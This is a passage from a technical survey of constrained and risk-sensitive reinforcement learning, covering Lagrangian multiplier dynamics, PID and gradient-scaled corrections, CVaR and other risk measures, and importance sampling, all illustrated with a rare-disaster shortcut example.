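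The proof requires policies that can choose at random. If the agent always had to take the same route, its best feasible reward would be 1 while the dual answer would still be 1.5, leaving a gap of 0.5. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap that is proportional to the network's distance from representing every random policy. They add that this distance may not be small, because most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A gap can also open when the designer is unsure of the environment and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability lies within a range, and the gap vanishes exactly when the range shrinks to a point.

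In the shortcut problem, every policy is equally good at the right multiplier, λ = 1, so knowing that multiplier exactly is not enough to determine how often to take the shortcut. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is therefore optimistic in concluding from the duality result that constrained learning is no harder than unconstrained learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multipliers.

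The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues has a similar limitation. It covers an algorithm that trains the policy almost to its optimum after each change of λ, and it assumes that every update of λ uses the policy's true average cost. The theorem guarantees that the dual value is close to the best feasible reward after enough updates, but it does not guarantee that the policy is close to the best feasible policy. At λ = 0.99 the dual value is 1.505, only 0.005 too high, yet the best policy always takes the shortcut and has twice the permitted cost. At λ = 1.01 the dual value is also 1.505, but the best policy never takes the shortcut. The algorithm would keep switching between these two policies for as long as it ran.

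The policies produced during training can meet the cost limit on average even when individual policies exceed it. Each update raises λ by at least η times the excess cost, so after K updates the average excess cost of the policies so far is at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK). If λ stays bounded, this bound shrinks towards zero as K grows. An operator who saved every policy and drew one at random for each episode would therefore meet the limit in the long run. However, engineers normally deploy the last policy or the one that tested best, and the bound does not guarantee that either one meets the limit.

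Paternain and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid with two bridges, where the shorter route crossed an unsafe bridge that the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. Finding an exact solution at each step effectively closed the gap, while taking single policy-gradient steps closed it more slowly and only approximately. The agent ended up using the safe bridge in both cases. This task is easier than the shortcut in one respect, because crossing the unsafe bridge always counts as a violation.

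These results also do not make training itself safe. Stooke and colleagues note that Reward Constrained Policy Optimization provably converges to a good feasible policy under certain assumptions, but that such proofs have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy. Many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

The shortcut example shows how large these violations can be. Suppose both updates use the true gradients and tiny steps, starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 0. The price is too low, so p rises, and the excess cost then raises λ. When λ reaches 1, p stops rising, but the cost stays over the limit until λ reaches 2. By then p is falling fast, and it drops well below 0.5 before λ comes back down. p and λ circle the solution forever. If λ and θ have the same learning rate, p swings between 0.28 and 0.72. The range widens to between 0.08 and 0.92 if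 λ's learning rate is ten times smaller than θ's, and to between 0.01 and 0.99 if it is a hundred times smaller. Over each full cycle, p averages exactly 0.5.

### How a rare disaster moves the price

The updates to λ so far have used the true average cost, but in practice the algorithm has only the average cost measured in the last batch. Suppose the agent always takes the shortcut and each batch has 100 episodes. The true average cost is 1, so λ should rise by 0.5η per batch. But with probability 0.905 the batch contains no disaster, so the measured cost is 0 and λ falls by 0.5η (or stays at zero if it is already there). If the batch contains one disaster, the measured cost is 10 and λ rises by 9.5η.

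The price λ therefore falls when it should rise in about nine batches out of ten. The jumps make up for this on average, because it takes 19 quiet batches to undo a jump and the next one usually comes sooner. But the standard deviation of the measured cost is 3.16, more than six times the true excess of 0.5, so the upward drift in λ takes about 40 batches, or 4,000 episodes, to match the accumulated noise.

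The step size determines how smoothly λ climbs and how many disasters happen first:

| Step size η | Change after a quiet batch | Change after one disaster | Batches for λ to climb from 0 to 1, at its average rate | Disasters on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.95 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.01 | −0.005 | +0.095 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.001 | −0.0005 | +0.0095 | 2,000 | 200 |

With a step size of 0.1, a single disaster can raise λ almost to the right value, and a second one soon afterwards would raise it far above that. With a step size of 0.001, λ is steady, but about 200 disasters happen before the penalty outweighs the benefit of the shortcut.

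Benchmark settings would make the jumps in λ even larger. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a batch of 20,000 steps contains only 20 episodes, and one disaster raises the measured cost to 50. At a step size of 0.035, λ then rises by 1.7 in a single update and takes 99 batches without a disaster to fall back. All 500 batches would contain about ten disasters, even if the agent never took the safe route.

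A large λ also does little in most batches, because they contain no disasters and the estimate of ∇J_c is therefore zero. The update then makes the shortcut more likely, whether λ is 1 or 1,000. A cost critic does not change this, because it serves only as a baseline. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ helps somewhat. At λ = 9, the update in such a batch pushes towards the shortcut a tenth as strongly as at λ = 0.

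When a disaster does appear, its effect depends on whether the policy or λ is updated first. Belouadah and colleagues' algorithm updates the policy first. With λ at their starting value of 0.001, a disastrous trip scores 2 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, the same as the safe route, so the first disaster in training would have little effect on the policy. Stooke and colleagues update λ first. With 100 shortcuts in the batch and a step size of 0.035, λ would already be about 0.33 when the policy changed, and the same trip would score about −330.

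### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues treat the swings as a problem of feedback control, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. The usual update adds up all past excess cost, which engineers call integral control. Integral control reacts late. In one of their runs, λ lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, so that the price peaked when the cost had already come back down to the limit. Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

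λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current excess cost, I is its running sum (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term responds immediately to a violation and drops away when the violation ends. The derivative term raises the price while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the usual method. In the shortcut example with true costs, even a small proportional term makes the swings die out, and p settles at 0.5.

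They tested this with PPO on Safety Gym, simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and incur costs when they touch hazards. Under the usual update, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. For a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 50, they varied K_I over a wide range. Raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the highest values also reduced the reward, apparently because λ was jumping between extremes. With a proportional term, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high for K_I up to 0.1. Across four tasks, with four runs per setting, the proportional term lowered the total excess cost during training for every K_I below about 0.1. In another test, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

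Sootla and colleagues, however, saw no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In their simulated car task, the PID version had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. Lowering the average cost therefore does not necessarily make high-cost episodes rarer. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) argues that PID control needs retuning for each environment. It replaces the PID rule with active disturbance rejection control, in which an observer estimates how the learning dynamics are changing and corrects λ accordingly. It reports up to 74% fewer violations.

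When disasters are rare, the controller's input is hard to measure accurately. In a batch of 100 shortcuts, Δ is either −0.5 or at least 9.5, never close to its true value of 0.5. Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms to cope with noisy estimates. Here the smoothing would have to span about 40 batches to reduce the noise to the size of the excess, and a proportional term that responds so slowly has lost most of its advantage.

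### Scaling the correction by the constraint's gradient

Belouadah and colleagues also start from the delay in λ, but they change the policy step. Their method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), accounts for how quickly the cost changes with the policy's parameters. Let g = J_c − d be the excess cost and ∇g its gradient. If g were linear, the shortest step back to the limit would have length g/‖∇g‖. For a given excess cost, the policy therefore has to move further when the gradient is small, while a long step overshoots when the gradient is large.

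CSPO builds this into the objective by adding a penalty of (α/2) w g² whenever g is positive, with w = 1/(‖∇g‖² + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The effect is to replace λ in the policy step by

λ + α w max(0, g).

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that one full corrective step should remove. Setting it to zero gives PPO-Lagrangian. The extra term is zero once the policy is within the limit, so the method has the same solutions as the original problem.

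Suppose the shortcut agent is at p = 0.75. The excess cost is 0.25 and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.1875, so the shortest step is 1.33. With α = 0.3, the correction alone would move θ by 0.4 and lower p to 0.67, removing about a third of the excess. At p = 0.99, the slope is only 0.0099, so the calculated step is 49.5, when 4.6 would be enough to reach the limit. Even with α = 0.3, the correction would send p almost to zero. To prevent this, Belouadah and colleagues cap w and smooth it from batch to batch.

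They compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. They also introduced a measure of recovery time: the number of training epochs, each with one batch of data, that a method needs to return below the limit after a violation. Results for four of the tasks, as final reward / final cost / recovery time, were:

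| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (navigation) | 21.8 / 22.0 / 7.1 | 6.4 / 25.1 / 6.5 | 23.8 / 23.7 / 3.1 |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 27.7 / 26.8 / 7.2 | 6.2 / 24.6 / 6.1 | 27.1 / 24.0 / 4.2 |
| Ant (speed limit) | 3,134 / 24.3 / 14.0 | 3,190 / 25.3 / 8.9 | 3,232 / 24.5 / 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 1,841 / 24.6 / 26.3 | 2,798 / 24.2 / 9.3 | 2,008 / 15.5 / 8.2 |

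CSPO recovered faster than both Lagrangian baselines in all nine tasks, but it did not always violate the limit less often. On PointGoal it had about 66 violations to PPO-Lagrangian's 112, but the two were level on Ant, and CSPO had more on a navigation task with buttons (104 against 83). It also did not always earn the highest reward; HalfCheetah is one exception. The low PID scores on the navigation tasks are hard to reconcile with the results of Stooke and colleagues and may be due to the settings.

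It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from scaling by the gradient. APPO, an earlier method, adds a similar penalty without that scaling. It recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, HalfCheetah and a humanoid. On PointGoal, APPO scored 23.1 and CSPO scored 23.8, a difference within the margin of error.

Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradient estimates weaken the method when costs are sparse. When disasters are as rare as those on the shortcut, a batch without one has a measured cost below the limit, so the correction switches off. The estimated slope in that batch is close to zero, which drives w to its cap. After several such batches, the smoothed w would still be near the cap when a disaster occurred, and the correction would be about as strong as the cap allows, whatever the true slope.

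### Sensitivity to the settings

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose a fixed one, but must still choose a starting value and a step size for the multiplier λ. Belouadah and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with four values of each. High starting values often made the policy too cautious, and low ones could lead to long violations or oscillating costs. The step size affected how stable training was. CSPO's results varied less, although a starting value of 0.1 also made it too cautious. Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that the starting value strongly affected their Lagrangian baselines, and they tuned it heavily.

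The right price differs widely between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for agents trained at eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The agents kept more than 75% of their unpenalised reward up to a multiplier of 1 in a simple grid world, 10 in two of the robot tasks and 30 in two others. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the trade-off between reward and cost on eight safety tasks and found the results highly sensitive to λ. Within a single task, how much a limit restricted the agent also depended on where it was set. In the shortcut example, a limit of 1 or more lets the agent take the shortcut every time, so the right price is zero. At a limit just below 1, the right price is 1. Testing a method at a loose limit may therefore reveal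 little about how it handles a tight one.

Some of the sensitivity comes only from the choice of units. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the best policy stays the same, but the right λ and the right step sizes become ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, ‖∇J‖/‖∇J_c‖, so that reward and cost have equal weight in the update at λ = 1. With this correction, the learning curves were nearly identical in tests with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. On the shortcut, however, a batch without a disaster has a cost gradient of zero, so the ratio is undefined. When a disaster does occur, the ratio shrinks its large gradient to the length of the reward gradient, and the gradient loses the size it needed to outweigh the batches without disasters.

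## Risk measures that weight the worst outcomes

A limit or penalty on average cost treats the shortcut the same as a route with a cost of exactly 1 on every trip. A risk measure replaces the average with a number that is higher for the shortcut. Designers can limit that number or include it in the objective.

### Four ways to measure risk

Let C be the total cost of an episode. The variance is the average squared distance of C from its mean. For an agent that always takes the shortcut, the mean is 1 and the variance is 999. Variance does not distinguish rare, enormous costs from frequent, moderate ones. A route that costs 0 or 63 with equal chance has almost the same variance (992), yet never costs more than 63. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) cites evidence that criteria combining mean and variance underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes. Finding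 the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance is also NP-hard, even when the environment's probabilities are known, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general (Prashanth and Fu, 2018, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*).

Entropic risk passes the cost through an exponential before averaging:

(1/β) log E[e^(βC)].

The parameter β sets how much weight large costs get. For small β, Prashanth and Fu expand the formula into the mean plus β/2 times the variance. For the shortcut at β = 0.01, this approximation is far too low. It gives about 6, while the exact value is about 314, because β times the cost of a disaster is 10, which is not small. The exact value also depends heavily on β, rising from 1.7 at β = 0.001 to 931 at β = 0.1. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues remark in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) that this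 parameter is often hard to choose.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst fraction 1 − α of episodes. At level 0.99, the worst 1% of the shortcut agent's episodes consists of the 0.1% that end in disaster and another 0.9% that cost nothing, so CVaR is 100. At level 0.999, the worst 0.1% are all disasters, so CVaR is 1,000.

Many texts define CVaR as the average cost given that the cost exceeds the VaR, the quantile at level α. That works for costs that vary continuously, but not here. The VaR at level 0.99 is 0. The average over episodes that cost more than 0 is 1,000, and the average over those that cost at least 0 is 1. Chow and colleagues use a formula that gives the right answer in every case:

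CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

The minimum occurs when ν equals the VaR. For the shortcut at level 0.99, setting ν = 0 gives 1/0.01 = 100, and any other ν gives more.

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the cost's quantiles, with weights that add up to one and never decrease as the cost rises. CVaR is the special case in which the weight is zero below level α and constant above it. Another special case is the expected highest cost in 100 episodes, which gives the quantile at level u a weight of 100u⁹⁹. For the shortcut, this expected cost is about 95.

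| Measure | Costs exactly 1 every time | Shortcut half the time | Always the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 500 | 999 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 1 | 249 | 314 |
| CVaR, level 0.99 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| CVaR, level 0.999 | 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Average of the worst cost in 100 episodes | 1 | 49 | 95 |

### The gradient of CVaR

CVaR has become the usual choice in safe reinforcement learning. Tamar and colleagues derived a policy gradient for it. They worked with rewards, so their worst outcomes were the lowest, but the same steps apply to costs. Let f(c) be the probability density of an episode's cost under the current policy, and let ν be the VaR. Then

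∫ f(c) dc = 1 − α and CVaR = (1/(1 − α)) ∫ c f(c) dc,

where both integrals run from ν upwards. A change in the policy's parameters alters the density and also moves the boundary ν. The first integral always equals 1 − α, so its gradient is zero:

∫ ∇f(c) dc − f(ν) ∇ν = 0.

Differentiating the second gives

∇CVaR = (1/(1 − α)) [ ∫ c ∇f(c) dc − ν f(ν) ∇ν ].

Replacing f(ν) ∇ν with ∫ ∇f(c) dc leaves (1/(1 − α)) ∫ (c − ν) ∇f(c) dc. The logarithm step from the REINFORCE derivation then turns this into an average over sampled episodes:

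∇CVaR = E[ (C − ν) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) | C ≥ ν ].

This estimator applies REINFORCE to the worst episodes, with the VaR as the baseline. Ordinary REINFORCE allows any baseline, but this estimator needs the VaR because subtracting it accounts for how the cutoff for the worst episodes moves as the policy changes. Tamar and colleagues show that without this baseline, the estimate does not converge to the true gradient and the error can be arbitrarily large.

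To estimate the gradient, the program runs N episodes, sorts them by cost, takes the VaR from the sorted list and averages the products over the worst (1 − α)N episodes. With 1,000 episodes and α = 0.99, the average includes only ten of them. Using an estimated VaR introduces a bias that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

Tamar and colleagues tried this on Tetris, with scores of 1, 4, 8 and 16 for clearing one to four lines at once, so waiting to clear several lines together could earn more points but was risky. They optimised the average score over the worst 5% of games, using 1,000 games per update. Compared with a player trained by an ordinary policy gradient, theirs had a lower average score but did better in its worst games. It also avoided building deep wells, which can lead to high scores but raise the stack. In a further test they used the worst 1% of 200 games, which is two games.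 The higher-scoring of the two sets the VaR and so gets a weight of zero, leaving a single game to determine each update. Importance sampling, covered in the next section, made learning more than twice as fast.

Hou and colleagues prove an upper bound proportional to 1/(N(1 − α)) on the squared error of an idealised version of this estimator. Moving from level 0.9 to level 0.99 can therefore require ten times as many episodes for the same absolute accuracy. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also aims to reduce this waste of samples. It adds quantile gradients to the CVaR gradient, and reports much better sample efficiency and policies that combine high returns with low risk in tasks where some other methods fail.

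In the shortcut example, discarding episodes loses little because their cost is zero, but the retained episodes usually have zero cost too. At p = 0.5 and level 0.99, the true gradient of CVaR is 25. A batch of 1,000 episodes has probability 0.61 of containing no disaster, in which case all the costs, the estimated VaR and the estimated gradient are zero. A batch with one disaster gives a gradient estimate of 50. Entropic risk has the same problem. Its gradient weights each episode by e^(βC), which at β = 0.01 makes a disaster count 22,000 times as much as an uneventful trip, but in a batch without disasters all the weights are equal.

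### A limit on CVaR

Tamar and colleagues put CVaR in the objective. Chow and colleagues kept the average as the objective and required the CVaR of a separate cost to stay within a limit d. Their Lagrangian, written here for a reward to be maximised, uses the formula with the minimum:

L = J(π) − λ ( ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) − d ).

Because ν is now a variable like any other, the program does not need to sort the episodes. After each batch it makes three updates:

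1. It raises ν if more than a fraction 1 − α of the episodes cost at least ν, and otherwise lowers it.
2. It changes the policy by REINFORCE, with R − λ max(C − ν, 0)/(1 − α) as the episode's score.
3. It updates λ as in the usual Lagrangian method, with the estimated CVaR in place of the average cost.

The step sizes shrink at different rates, so ν adapts fastest and λ slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy then converges to a local optimum. In an advertising problem, their algorithms kept worst-case revenue above a yearly target. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) had taken a similar approach and added importance sampling to estimate CVaR faster.

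In episodes with several steps, the agent has to track its cost so far, as it does under a limit on every episode. The CVaR of the whole episode also isn't the sum of the CVaRs of each step, so an ordinary critic cannot learn it. Chow and colleagues solve both problems by adding a variable to the state that starts at ν and falls with each cost, like Sootla and colleagues' budget. When the episode ends, the agent receives a penalty of λ/(1 − α) for every unit by which the variable is below zero. An ordinary critic can then learn the task step by step.

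### When CVaR is only the average in other units

Suppose an episode costs either 0 or L, and let q be the probability that it costs L. If q is at most 1 − α, all the disasters fall within the worst fraction 1 − α of episodes, and

CVaR = qL/(1 − α).

The average cost is qL, so CVaR is the average divided by a constant. A limit of 50 on CVaR at level 0.99 allows the same policies as a limit of 0.5 on the average, and the best of them again takes the shortcut half the time. CVaR also gives no better signal for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier, because in a batch of 100 shortcuts with at most one disaster, the measured excess is 100 times what it was for the average.

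Raising the level does not help. At level 0.9999, CVaR is 1,000 for every p above 0.1, because the worst 0.01% of episodes are then all disasters. If an agent at p = 0.5 takes the shortcut slightly less often, its CVaR does not change, so the true gradient there is zero. Below p = 0.1, CVaR is again a multiple of the average.

The other measures in the table do no better, because the distribution of a two-valued cost depends only on q. All of them rise with the number of shortcuts, so a limit on any of them limits how often the agent may take the shortcut, which the designer could have stated as a limit on an average.

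Limiting CVaR can do more than limiting average cost when a policy can reduce ordinary costs by risking disasters. Suppose the safe route is bumpy and causes 2 units of wear per trip, while the shortcut causes no wear except in a disaster. The average cost is then 2 for the safe route and 1 for the shortcut, so every extra trip by the shortcut lowers the average. No limit on average cost can therefore make the agent take the shortcut less often. CVaR at level 0.99 is 2 for the safe route and 100 for the shortcut. With a CVaR limit of 10, the agent can take the shortcut in at most about 8% of episodes.

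### Estimating the tail with a critic

Many later methods train a critic to predict the distribution of future cost for each action, and calculate CVaR from the prediction. The best-known example is Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), which Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced in 2021. It builds on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards the policy for staying random. As *GIN* (2022) describes it, WCSAC predicts the mean μ and the variance σ² of the cost and treats the distribution as normal. CVaR is then

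μ + σ φ(z)/(1 − α),

where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. WCSAC subtracts this value from the predicted reward, multiplied by a weight that it adjusts like a Lagrange multiplier.

For the shortcut, a critic that knew the mean and the variance exactly would still get CVaR wrong:

| Level | True CVaR | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 56 |
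| 0.95 | 20 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 85 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 107 |

The approximation makes the agent too cautious at the lower levels and far too confident at the highest level, which a designer would choose to avoid rare disasters.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) uses the same normal approximation for a driving task. The method needs a CVaR value for every sample in every update, and the approximation gives a formula that takes little computation. The paper argues that the normal distribution's thin tails matter little when the collision penalty limits how bad an episode can be. The cost in the shortcut example is also limited, yet the approximation underestimates its CVaR by a factor of nine at level 0.999. The error depends on how many standard deviations the worst cost lies from the mean, which is about 32 for the shortcut.

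Critics that predict a set of quantiles don't assume the cost distribution has a particular shape. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) trains such a critic for cost and uses the resulting CVaR to update λ. It proves that CVaR gives a stronger signal of a violation than the average cost does. For costs like the shortcut's, the signal is stronger only because CVaR is a multiple of the average. A quantile critic also learns from samples, so its predicted tail can include a disaster only after the agent has had one.

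Averaging the CVaR of each starting state can also understate the risk over all episodes. Suppose that one starting state in a hundred always leads to a cost of 100 and the others always lead to a cost of 0. Within each state the cost is certain, so the average of the states' CVaRs is 1, but CVaR at level 0.99 over all episodes is 100. In the navigation tests in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), a quantile version of WCSAC earned the highest rewards but exceeded the cost limits, which the paper attributes to this gap.

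### Spectral limits

The same paper uses a method called spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization (SRCPO) to limit spectral risk measures in general. The method is meant to improve on earlier ones, including Chow and colleagues', which guarantee only a local optimum.

SRCPO first approximates the quantile weights with a step function. The risk measure then becomes a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, so each step needs its own threshold, which plays the role of ν. The approximation error is at most proportional to one over the number of steps. For fixed thresholds, SRCPO looks for the best policy that meets the limits. To choose the thresholds, it keeps a probability distribution over candidates and shifts it towards those whose policies earn the most reward within the limits. Searching over a distribution makes the method less likely to settle on thresholds that are only locally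 best. SRCPO converges to the global optimum if the numbers of states, actions and candidate thresholds are finite.

The experiments used CVaR limits. In four navigation tasks, a simulated point or car robot had to reach a target or press a button without hitting obstacles. In other tasks, two- and four-legged robots had to walk at a target speed while meeting limits on balance, body height and step timing. Among the methods that met the limits, SRCPO earned the highest reward in every task. For a fair comparison, the experiments left the running total of cost out of SRCPO's state. The theory relies on that total, so the results support the algorithm more than they confirm the theorem.

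### Measuring risk at each step

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply the risk measure to single steps. An optimized certainty equivalent has the form

min over t of { t + E[g(Z − t)] },

where Z is a loss and g decides how heavily to count losses above t. Choosing g(x) = max(x, 0)/(1 − α) gives CVaR. Lee and colleagues let Z be the loss at a step drawn at random from all the steps that the policy takes, with earlier steps counting more.

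When t is fixed, each step's adjusted cost depends only on the current state and action, so the task is an ordinary CMDP. The zero-duality-gap result of Paternain and colleagues then applies, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limits. If this holds for a range of t around the best value, the Lagrangian problem has the same solution as the original. Lee and colleagues point out that Chow and colleagues have no such result. Lee and colleagues' algorithm trains a policy with PPO, takes one step in λ and t, and repeats.

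They tested it on a simple simulated robot, adding random noise to its actions, and compared it with PPO without any constraint. The figures are averages over the last ten test episodes:

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, risk-limited | Reward, PPO | Reward, risk-limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

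In these tasks the cost of each step is either 0 or 1, as in the earlier two-value case, so the CVaR limit amounts to a stricter limit on the share of unsafe steps. The informative comparison would have been with an ordinary Lagrangian method under that stricter limit. Ten episodes without a violation are also consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 25%. The speed-limit tasks test the risk measure better because speed varies continuously. In them, t settled at the matching upper quantile of the robot's speed, as the theory predicts, but only after long training and careful tuning of the step sizes.

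### Disagreement among cost critics

BCPPO (Hou and colleagues, August 2026) estimates the tail from the predictions of five cost critics rather than from sampled costs. At each action, it takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these predictions and sets a reference level K above μ. It then uses Louis Bachelier's 1900 option-pricing formula to calculate how far, on average, a normal variable with that mean and standard deviation would exceed K.

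Since K is μ plus a fixed multiple of σ, the mean cancels out and the penalty is a constant times σ, where the constant is 0.0145 at the default settings. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that penalising σ directly, with a suitable weight, would be algebraically identical. The option formula offers a way to interpret the penalty but adds no information about risk beyond σ.

BCPPO adds the disagreement penalty to the cost advantage, rescales the result and multiplies it by λ, which a PID controller adjusts according to the average cost. When the average cost is well below the limit, λ is zero, so the penalty has no effect.

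In the main experiment, the researchers trained seven methods on five tasks, with five runs per method on each task (175 runs). They replaced the tasks' own costs with a small penalty for large actions and an occasional spike. They tested each policy in 20 episodes, so CVaR at level 0.95 was the cost of the worst episode. The table gives reward / CVaR for four tasks. CPPO applies the cost signal only to the worst sampled episodes, and QR PPO uses a quantile critic.

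| | Goal | Push | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost per step | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.016 | 3.4 |
| BCPPO | 17.4 / 0.17 | 0.72 / 0.20 | 773 / 0.013 | 1,287 / 0.16 |
| CPPO | 17.1 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.28 | 607 / 0.009 | 910 / 0.07 |
| QR PPO | 10.0 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 533 / 0.011 | 797 / 0.12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 / 2.01 | 0.41 / 1.33 | 3,498 / 0.099 | 3,943 / 0.54 |
| WCSAC | −0.01 / 0.006 | −2.25 / 1.08 | 3,129 / 0.016 | −195 / 4.44 |

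No other method had both a higher average reward and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO in any task. This is a modest claim, because it can hold for a method anywhere on the trade-off between reward and CVaR. BCPPO was better on both measures in 13 of 30 comparisons, but the confidence intervals supported this in only three. On the Goal task, CPPO earned nearly the same reward as BCPPO with less than a third of the tail cost, although the results varied widely between runs.

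In 18 of the experiment's 175 runs, the final policy's average cost was within the limit but its CVaR was above it, so checking only the average would have missed the high costs in the tail.

The contribution of the disagreement penalty is less clear. In shorter runs without it, reward fell on the button task, CVaR rose on Push, and both got worse on Hopper, with large variation between runs. In a separate test, Hou and colleagues removed one region of the training data and retrained the critics. Disagreement then identified that region better than it did when they removed the same amount of data elsewhere. The penalty therefore responds to situations that the agent has seldom visited, which makes it a remedy for rare actions. Hou and colleagues say that it does not control random hazards that the data cover well. The shortcut becomes such a hazard once the agent has taken it many times.

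### Are these methods too cautious?

The usual complaint about risk measures is that they reduce reward too much. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, trained WCSAC and five other methods on two Safety Gym navigation tasks for ten million steps, with a cost limit of 25. WCSAC was among the best at avoiding violations, but it sacrificed a lot of reward. In Lee and colleagues' button task, the risk-limited agent earned only about a tenth as much reward as the unconstrained agent.

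Part of this comes from how researchers set the limit. CVaR is never lower than the average, so a limit of 25 on CVaR is stricter than a limit of 25 on the average. In the shortcut example, a limit of 0.5 on the average allows a reward of 1.5, but a limit of 0.5 on CVaR at level 0.99 allows only 1.005. Raising the CVaR limit to 50 allows a reward of 1.5 too. Comparing methods under the same numerical limit is therefore a poor way to test whether risk measures waste reward.

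The risk level also matters. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared its method with a nearly risk-neutral version of WCSAC, which averages over the worst 90% of outcomes, because that setting had performed best on both reward and cost. However, averaging over so many outcomes leaves little protection against rare disasters. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* trains one policy on randomly drawn risk levels, so the operator can choose a level after training.

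SRCPO's results support a different reply, that poor optimisation causes some of the lost reward. SRCPO earned more reward than the other methods that met the same CVaR limits. The paper suggests that the other methods got stuck in local optima, especially on the walking tasks, where an untrained robot falls over and incurs high costs from the start. Lee and colleagues add that a limit can guide an agent towards the task. This happened in one of their four navigation tasks, Push, where the constrained agent earned more reward than the unconstrained one.

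On Ant, BCPPO earned a third of PPO-Lagrangian's reward, and its cost was less than 4% of the limit. Its safety penalty can hardly be responsible, because λ was above zero in only 0.1% of the recorded updates and BCPPO was running as plain PPO the rest of the time. The gap probably reflects differences in the implementations and their settings. PPO-Lagrangian came from an established software library, whereas Hou and colleagues implemented BCPPO, CPPO and QR PPO themselves. CPPO and QR PPO had similarly low rewards on Ant and Hopper.

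## Getting a training signal from disasters that seldom occur

Cost limits, Lagrange multipliers and risk measures change how an algorithm responds to a disaster that is already in its data. But in the shortcut example, most batches contain no disasters. One remedy is a simulator that produces disasters more often than they really happen. Where that is impossible, a statistical model may be able to extrapolate from mild accidents to severe ones, or testers can search for the conditions under which an agent fails.

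### Importance sampling

Suppose the designer has a simulator of the shortcut and raises the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 10%. Disasters are then 100 times too common. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each episode's contribution by a weight:

weight = true probability of the outcome / simulated probability of the outcome.

A disaster gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and an uneventful trip gets 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. One simulated shortcut in ten therefore adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the total cost, and the others add nothing, which gives the correct average of 1.

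The altered simulator also reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of 111. The cost of a single shortcut has a variance of 999 with plain sampling, while the weighted cost has a variance of 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9 with the altered simulator.

| Simulated disaster rate | Weight of a disaster | Variance per shortcut | Shortcuts needed for a 10% standard error | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
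| 0.1% (the true rate) | 1 | 999 | 99,900 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 99 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 9 | 900 | 90 |
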